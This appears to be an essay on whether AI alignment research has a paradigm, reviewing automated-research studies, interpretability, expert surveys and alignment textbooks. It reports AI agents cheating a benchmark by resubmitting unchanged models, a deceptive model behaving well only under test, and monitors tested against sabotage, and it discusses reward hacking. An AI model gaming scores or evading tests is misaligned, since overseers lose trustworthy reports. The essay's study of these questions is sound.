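If a model resists 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. If a model closed 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, the geometric mean would be √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. If it didn't improve at all on one of them, the mean would be 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one score and ignoring the rest. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

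For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in longer conversations where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and improve it. The agents found a better method for each of the seven failures the ideas covered, in 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, since each of their results was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, for three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's other abilities. Experienced researchers knew much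 more about how to score a solution to these problems than about how to find one.

The agents' proposals also suggest that some methods have become standard. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers trained on the same exemplars would choose similar methods in much the same way. But the agents were copies of one model and could read one another's results, so they probably agreed more than 50 people given the same literature would have.

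A student could repeat this work on a small scale and know within an hour or so whether her method had beaten the untrained model. The exercise would have an agreed score, though researchers might disagree about what it means. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks without asking other researchers whether they accepted them. They acknowledge that the benchmarks are only stand-ins for bad behaviour in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Someone who fears a takeover could add that a system capable of serious deception might recognise a test for deception and behave well. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

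### Interpretability's borrowed paradigm

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by working out what its internal parts do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that people often call the field pre-paradigmatic. It also notes that several of the field's basic problems are unsolved and that critics question its methods and the significance of its results.

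Sharkey argues that interpretability research has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks. Interpretability researchers adopted the idea that networks represent things, often across many neurons at once. They look for the inputs that excite a neuron most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network to see what changes.

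Sharkey identifies two "waves" within this paradigm. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly examined single neurons, and showing that one responded to something recognisable was enough to count as a contribution. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In 2022 a study of small networks made a convincing case for an explanation called *superposition*, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons.

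Suppose a network with two neurons has to track cats, cars and rain. It can give each of them a direction in the plane formed by the two neurons' activity, with the directions 120 degrees apart. A cat then produces a reading of 1 in the cat direction and −0.5 in the other two, and the network can ignore negative readings. If a cat and a car appear together, both readings drop to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only for things that seldom occur together. Each neuron also responds to unrelated things.

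Researchers soon began to recover the separate directions, which they call *features*, using *sparse dictionary learning*, a technique from neuroscience. For about three years this work met both of Kuhn's conditions by attracting many people and giving them puzzles to solve. For example, the technique tended to underestimate how strongly a feature was active, and several teams published corrections.

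By 2025, according to Sharkey, the second wave was in crisis. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature. When they used a larger dictionary, one feature often split into several. Attempts to use features for practical tasks had mixed results. Sharkey hopes his team's approach, which takes apart a network's fixed connections instead of its changing activity, will solve these problems, but he says it is at an early stage.

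Commenters on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* challenged its account of where the field's ideas came from. One pointed out that many of these ideas date from a time when neuroscience and AI were not clearly separate, and that nearly every science switches things off to see what happens. Another complained that Sharkey had left out earlier research on explaining machine learning, which had already run into the same weaknesses. Sharkey grants that interpretability may well be pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. He also told a commenter that he wasn't sure the question made much difference to what researchers should do.

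A textbook author could set exercises on sparse dictionaries but would struggle to define what the dictionaries are supposed to find. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, which scores several candidate paradigms, suggests which material has better support. It gives 4.5 out of 5 for evidence to a mathematical description of the *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, as a sum of simpler circuits. Superposition gets only 3 because other explanations might account for the same neurons. But the post compares the transformer description to an account of an animal's chemistry, which could be complete without showing whether the animal has goals.

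### Supervising stronger systems and defining an agent

Researchers who work on supervising systems more capable than people have many problems to study, but it is hard to name a solution that rival groups accept as a model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, explains part of the difficulty. If AI agents do most of the alignment research, much of the work will be too vague for people to check reliably, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The agents and their supervisors may therefore miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about researchers who wrongly believe they have found a solution than about those who know they haven't.

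Some parts of the alignment problem can be scored. To test a monitoring system, for instance, researchers can have one model attempt sabotage and count how often the monitor catches it, although the result depends on how good that model is at sabotage.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best set of 2,400 examples raised the early version's score in behavioural audits to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But Sonnet and Opus were close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on the index the study used, and an automated audit could grade the behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues,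 in which nobody can tell good work from bad.

Theories of agency, which try to explain what it means for a system to have goals, are further from meeting Kuhn's conditions. They leave many open questions, but none has drawn the other schools away from their own work, and experiments rarely decide between them. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) observe that many tasks in managing AI risk lack feedback from experience and call for the kind of argument philosophers use. To measure how well AI models do this work, they had to rely partly on experts' ratings of arguments.

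People who fear a takeover often study the "preferences" of current models as a substitute for the goals of future ones. Jha and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what it would mean for a model to have anything like preferences. Because the theorems about rational choice have proofs, a textbook author could set exercises on them that every school of thought would mark the same way. The schools would still disagree about whether the theorems describe the systems that companies are building.

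### How far researchers agree on what to work on

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. For each area, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements, that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm and that spending 10 million dollars on it over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

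The study of how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth, with nine ratings for importance, averaging 4.67, and nine for tractability, averaging 4.22. Respondents rated eight areas as very important but not tractable on that budget, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.

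The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is weak evidence of agreement. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, and each area got about five ratings. The survey mainly invited people who had written important papers in these areas and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well, so it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. To measure agreement about priorities, a survey would have to ask interpretability researchers about oversight and vice versa, much as Lodahl and Gordon asked physicists about sociology.

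Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured agreement more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. For each question, four of them gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often the two researchers in the other pair shared each researcher's preferences between proposals.

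Before the discussions they agreed 53% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so talking did not help overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in 65 of the 353 post-discussion comparisons.

Baig and colleagues wanted a test for AI models, so they kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs in the final test, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. The 77% is a reasonable target for a model, but it greatly overstates how much safety researchers agree, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs with clear preferences.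 A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people had discussed their choices and the models had not.

The 53% probably understates agreement. One model wrote all the proposals, and some may have been about equally good. The researchers sometimes judged work outside their specialities, and another commenter worked out that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Even a reliable figure near 50% would not prove that alignment is pre-paradigmatic. Research proposals are frontier work, and Cole found that physicists disagreed about frontier work about as much as sociologists did. Nobody has given the same test to physicists, or asked alignment researchers to judge something closer to the field's core, such as which ten results every student should know.

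The recorded discussions may be more useful to a textbook author than the percentages. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal and 9% from not knowing about earlier research, which a good textbook might reduce. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. The largest identified group, at 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Researchers can already test whether a technique works on a larger model, but they can't yet run experiments on future systems.

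## Alignment textbooks and curricula written so far

Several people have written alignment textbooks before the field has settled, and some of them hope to unify it. Hendrycks (2024) lists "consolidating fragmented knowledge on AI risk" among his main goals in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Lambert (2025) wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on a much narrower subject because that subject had no standard references. In *The RLHF Book*, a note to early buyers, he said he wanted to write "the canonical reference for RLHF".

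Kuhn expected textbooks to follow a great success. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, an early draft of one textbook chapter, instead followed a year in which its author saw no major breakthroughs in alignment. The author took the opportunity to consolidate what was already known.

### What the authors chose to cover

That draft became part of *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Its nine chapters begin with what AI systems can do, what could go wrong, and what people might do about it, including governance. The later, technical chapters cover evaluations, specification (telling a system what we want), generalisation (what it pursues in new situations), scalable oversight and interpretability. The chapters are ordered as an argument. For instance, the specification chapter ends with the limits of human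 feedback, which lead into the chapters on generalisation and oversight.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, assumes no technical background and takes much of his material from older disciplines, with chapters on safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and game theory. Of the book's roughly 490 pages, 61 are on making a single AI system safe and 84 are on why groups fail to cooperate. He says he chose "time-tested" frameworks to help readers adapt as AI changes. He left out misinformation, privacy breaches and several other present harms because other authors had already covered them well.

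*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a survey meant partly for beginners, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026. Ji, Qiu and colleagues also run a website with tutorials. The survey names robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE) as the objectives of alignment, and divides the work into two halves. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is an example of *forward alignment*. *Backward alignment* gathers evidence about a system and governs it accordingly, as when a developer tests the chatbot for deception before release or a government restricts how she can use it.

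Lambert's 17 chapters largely follow the stages of training a language model. They start with examples of good answers, move on to a reward model and then reinforcement learning, and later cover the human data and the ways training goes wrong. Lambert warns readers that the book is not a comprehensive textbook.

### How far the contents overlap

The table below compares how all four works treat each specific subject that has its own chapter in the *Atlas*, Hendrycks's book or the survey. "Part" means a section or a named topic within a chapter. The table omits background on how AI works, and chapters that cover several subjects, such as the *Atlas*'s "Strategies" and Hendrycks's "Single-Agent Safety".

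| Subject | *Atlas* | Hendrycks | Ji and colleagues | Lambert | Works covering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Chapter | Part | Part | Chapter | 4 |
| Pursuit of a flawed reward | Chapter | Part | Part | Chapter | 4 |
| Governance | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter | – | 3 |
| Overview of risks | Chapter | Chapter | Part | – | 3 |
| Interpretability | Chapter | Part | Part | – | 3 |
| Learning from human feedback | Part | – | Chapter | Whole book | 3 |
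| Human values and preferences | – | Chapter | Part | Chapter | 3 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Chapter | – | Chapter | – | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | Chapter | – | Part | – | 2 |
| Growth in AI capabilities | Chapter | Part | – | – | 2 |
| Safety engineering | – | Chapter | – | – | 1 |
| Complex systems | – | Chapter | – | – | 1 |
| Collective action problems | – | Chapter | – | – | 1 |

Two of the 13 subjects appear in all four works, and five more appear in three. Governance is the only subject with a chapter in each of the three general works. The works don't yet share a common set of chapters, unlike psychology textbooks, which have nearly the same chapters but differ in their terms.

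Even the two subjects that all four cover differ more than the headings suggest. Lambert's evaluation chapter is mostly about scoring a model's abilities reliably, for example by making sure test questions have not leaked into its training data. Grey and colleagues want to find out whether a system could deceive people or copy itself, and whether it tends to.

The *Atlas* and the survey are much closer to each other. Together they cover 10 of the subjects, and 8 appear in both. The *Atlas* and Hendrycks's book share 6 of the 13 they cover together, or 7 if his sections on emergent goals and goal drift count as goal misgeneralisation. Students were already reading drafts of the *Atlas* in 2023, the year the survey first came out, so copying is unlikely to explain all of the overlap. Like Samuelson and Tarshis, the two groups probably recorded a selection that others in their part of the field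 had already made. Researchers in that part worry about advanced systems with goals of their own, and the overlap is only weak evidence of what researchers elsewhere would choose.

### Four names for one problem

All four works discuss systems that earn a high score without doing what their designers wanted, like Sutton and Barto's chess program that captures pieces but loses the game. Grey and colleagues call this *specification gaming*, Hendrycks calls it *proxy gaming*, and Ji and colleagues call it *reward hacking*. Lambert writes about *over-optimisation*. The *Atlas* team complained in an early application on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that competing terms like these confuse students.

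The names differ slightly in meaning. Ji and colleagues count reward hacking as one kind of specification gaming, and Grey and colleagues do much the same. *Over-optimisation* also suggests a different remedy. A developer who blames the specification will try to write a better one, while one who thinks she has optimised too far may keep the same reward and stop earlier, or penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Fleck made a similar point about definitions of syphilis.

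Ji and colleagues also separate reward hacking from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Their example is an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. The reward for getting the coin was correct, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots. Suppose a model trained to be helpful and harmless gives a dangerous answer. The model has misgeneralised if the people who rated its training answers would have scored this one badly, but it has hacked the reward if they would have scored it highly for being helpful. Two students could therefore classify the same answer differently, and neither could show the other was wrong without knowing how the raters had scored answers.

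The word "alignment" also means different things in these texts. Ji and colleagues include robustness, interpretability and governance in it. In Hendrycks's book, alignment is a 19-page section, mainly about deception and power-seeking, alongside separate sections on robustness and monitoring. Lambert mostly uses the word to mean matching a model's answers to people's preferences. These uses correspond only loosely to the three aims that Jha and colleagues describe, but a student who moved from one book to another would have to relearn what "alignment" means.

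### Exercises, history and revision

| | *Atlas* | Hendrycks | Ji and colleagues | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Discussion questions, projects | Quizzes, discussion questions, projects | None | Coding experiments |
| History | No chapter | A timeline of AI designs | No chapter | A short chapter that leads to ChatGPT |
| Revision | Online, chapter by chapter | An updated, shorter online course | Successive preprints and a website | Online, alongside a 2026 print edition |
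| Known use | A master's course, boot camps, reading groups | The Center for AI Safety's own course | No figures | Lambert's own video course |

The subjects Hendrycks borrows from other fields are the easiest to set exercises on. Engineers, for example, count the "nines" in a system's reliability. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines and fails once in a thousand uses, and a fourth nine would make failures ten times rarer. Any engineer would mark an exercise on this the same way, but alignment researchers would still dispute whether the calculation is useful for a system that might behave well only during testing.

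Participants in the Center for AI Safety's course finish with four-week projects of their own. The Center's *Featured Projects* lists 2025 prizewinners on detecting hijacked AI agents and on China's computing power, and an honourable mention for an essay on whether AI systems reason. A teacher can judge how well each participant argued but has no answer key for the projects.

Several chapters of Lambert's book suggest experiments and include code to run. A student who trains a reward model can test it on comparisons left out of its training. If the model picks the answer that people preferred in 70 pairs out of 100, anyone who repeats the count will also get 70. But Lambert cautions that published results in this area are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings, and he tells readers to study several papers on each topic. Such an experiment can show that a model has learned the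 raters' preferences, but not whether those are the right preferences to learn. Lambert gives that question a chapter and doesn't claim to settle it.

Lambert is also the only one of these authors with a chapter on the history of his subject, "A Tiny History of RLHF". He says that he deliberately concentrated on work that led to ChatGPT. This is the kind of history Kuhn described, in which earlier researchers seem to be working towards the present. In TAMER, an early project, people scored a program's actions so that it could learn what they wanted. In 2017, researchers trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. Neither group was building a chatbot, and Lambert acknowledges that some of the most important papers had quite different applications.

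Elsewhere Lambert is frank about old disputes. In 2023 many developers thought that training a model on good examples was enough, without human feedback. Some researchers proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its initial, general training and that later training mostly teaches it a format. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and that much of its ability comes from the initial training. But he calls the hypothesis wrong, because developers have since raised models' scores on many reasoning tests by using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Students at least learn about the dispute, though from someone who took part in it.

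The clearest omission is in the *Atlas*, which has no chapter on *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what it means to be an agent. The early plan on Manifund included one among its ten chapters, and the other nine survive in some form. A later funding request, Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, proposed a chapter on cooperation between AI systems if it raised €94,000, another on cybersecurity for €134,000, and a third on agent foundations for €183,000. The request ranked agent foundations behind other work without arguing that this school was mistaken, and a student who reads only the finished chapters can't tell that anyone made the choice.

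### Keeping the books current

Sommerfeld revised his textbook almost every year, and alignment textbook writers have had to work faster. The *Atlas* team estimated on Manifund that a proper update takes at least 20 hours per section. The book has nine chapters of three to five sections each, so updating all of it would take 540 to 900 hours, or roughly three to five months for the team's one full-time worker. The team warned funders that "our content could become outdated faster than we can update it manually". They were building an AI tool to help sort through new research, and said that if it did not work well enough, they would need more money or have to cover less.

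Lambert began his book in May 2024 and has revised it constantly since. He reported in *RLHF Book status update* that one month's revisions had taken it from about 150 pages to 200. He added a section on a new training method just before the book went to print in July 2026, but conceded in *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* that the title was already "a little outdated", because human feedback had become one part of a larger set of methods called *post-training*. On the website of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) tracks the differences between the printed and online versions and says he may rename a second edition after post-training.

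He had tried to avoid this problem by covering methods that had repeatedly proved useful and leaving out the newest research. He called the result "the first stable literature for RLHF". He may be right that the methods have stabilised, since a textbook can keep most of its contents even when its topic becomes part of a larger subject. Much of the mathematics of the old quantum theory survived this way.

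The older frameworks in Hendrycks's book should need less revision. A chapter on the prisoner's dilemma will probably still be accurate in ten years, however AI systems change. But these frameworks leave him less room for current research. The *Atlas* points out that he fits evaluation, monitoring and interpretability into a single section, while it devotes separate chapters to evaluation and interpretability. His book's website now recommends a free Coursera course that Hendrycks developed as a shorter, more up-to-date version.

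### What students actually read

For several years, the closest thing to a standard alignment textbook was the reading list for AI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact that assigns selected blog posts and research papers. According to an early application on Manifund, most AI safety courses in the world used its syllabus or a variation of it. A reading list can set which problems a field studies and in what order, much as a textbook does, but its authors each keep their own terms and assumptions.

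Students found this hard. Markov Grey, the *Atlas*'s main author, took part in several of these courses. He reported that about half of the students usually left by the fourth week, and groups of ten or twelve often ended with two or three. In 2022 he began writing one-page summaries of the readings, which other groups passed around. He and two colleagues then spent seven or eight months drafting chapters before they had any funding. They told funders that 90% of participants at one series of boot camps preferred their draft to BlueDot's materials. These figures deserve some caution because they were seeking money to replace those materials, but groups in Germany and Russia started using the drafts without being asked.

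CeSIA's *Impact* puts the *Atlas*'s current readership at about 150 university students a year and more than 550 people in AI safety groups. The students include 30 to 50 in Vancouver, in what CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* page calls a reading group. That page lists 31 completed courses, most of them boot camps or volunteer programmes. Only two were part of a degree programme, and both were runs of the same master's course in Paris, which the *Atlas*'s authors helped to teach and partly turned into the book. So the *Atlas* has attracted willing readers, but there is little sign yet that departments with no connection to its authors assign it, as many departments did with Samuelson's book.

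University courses seem to rely mainly on papers and projects. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compared courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. It found that the university courses commonly teach how current AI works, then some safety concepts, then how to test a system and analyse its failures. The comparison mentions readings, presentations and coding projects but no set textbook. However, counting textbooks was not the paper's aim, and most of the course pages it used date from 2024.

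Tan and colleagues also describe their own seven-week course in Japan, which had 35 students in 2024. Each team picked a possible AI failure and planned how to test for it and reduce the risk. Teachers graded the teams on how clearly they analysed the risk, how suitable their tests were, and how well they argued. Like the psychology students Smyth described, the students may have learned standards of evidence more than settled results.

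*AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) sets out the programme of a five-day course at Oxford in October 2025. The course covered the alignment problem, training methods and evaluation, interpretability and monitoring, and governance, much the same subjects as the *Atlas*. Students spent their afternoons in labs, where they studied misbehaving agents in simple grid worlds and altered the internal activity of a language model to see what changed. To pass, they also had to write 1,500 words on an alignment failure of their choice. The syllabus names no textbook, and some of the guest lecturers were researchers whose work the students were studying. One short course can't represent the rest, and nobody seems to have published a count of what universities assigned in 2025 or 2026, or of how many assign Hendrycks's or Lambert's book.

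### The route through a general textbook

Most computer science students never take an alignment course, but many take an introduction to AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* has long been the standard text for that course. Earlier editions presented AI as the design of machines that pursue an objective their designers supply. The fourth edition, published in 2020, dropped the assumption that the machine's objective is fixed and known. The machine may instead be uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them.

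Suppose a household robot is considering an action and estimates an 80% chance that its owner would value it at 10 and a 20% chance that she would value it at −20. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it lets her decide, and she stops it only when she dislikes the action, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot does better by leaving her in control. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would gain nothing by letting her stop it.

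Russell and Norvig's textbook can reach students who have never heard of alignment, but the change may not affect them much. The opening chapter's section on the risks and benefits of AI is only about three pages long, and search, planning and many of the book's other techniques still start from a stated goal. A student could solve most of the exercises without doubting the objective. It is unknown how many teachers assign the new material.

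The new assumption also comes from one school of alignment research. Russell helped to develop *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine and a person work together towards a goal that only the person knows. Ji and colleagues list it as one of five approaches to scalable oversight, alongside having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Students of the general textbook therefore learn this idea as part of the definition of AI, although the survey presents it as one proposal among several.
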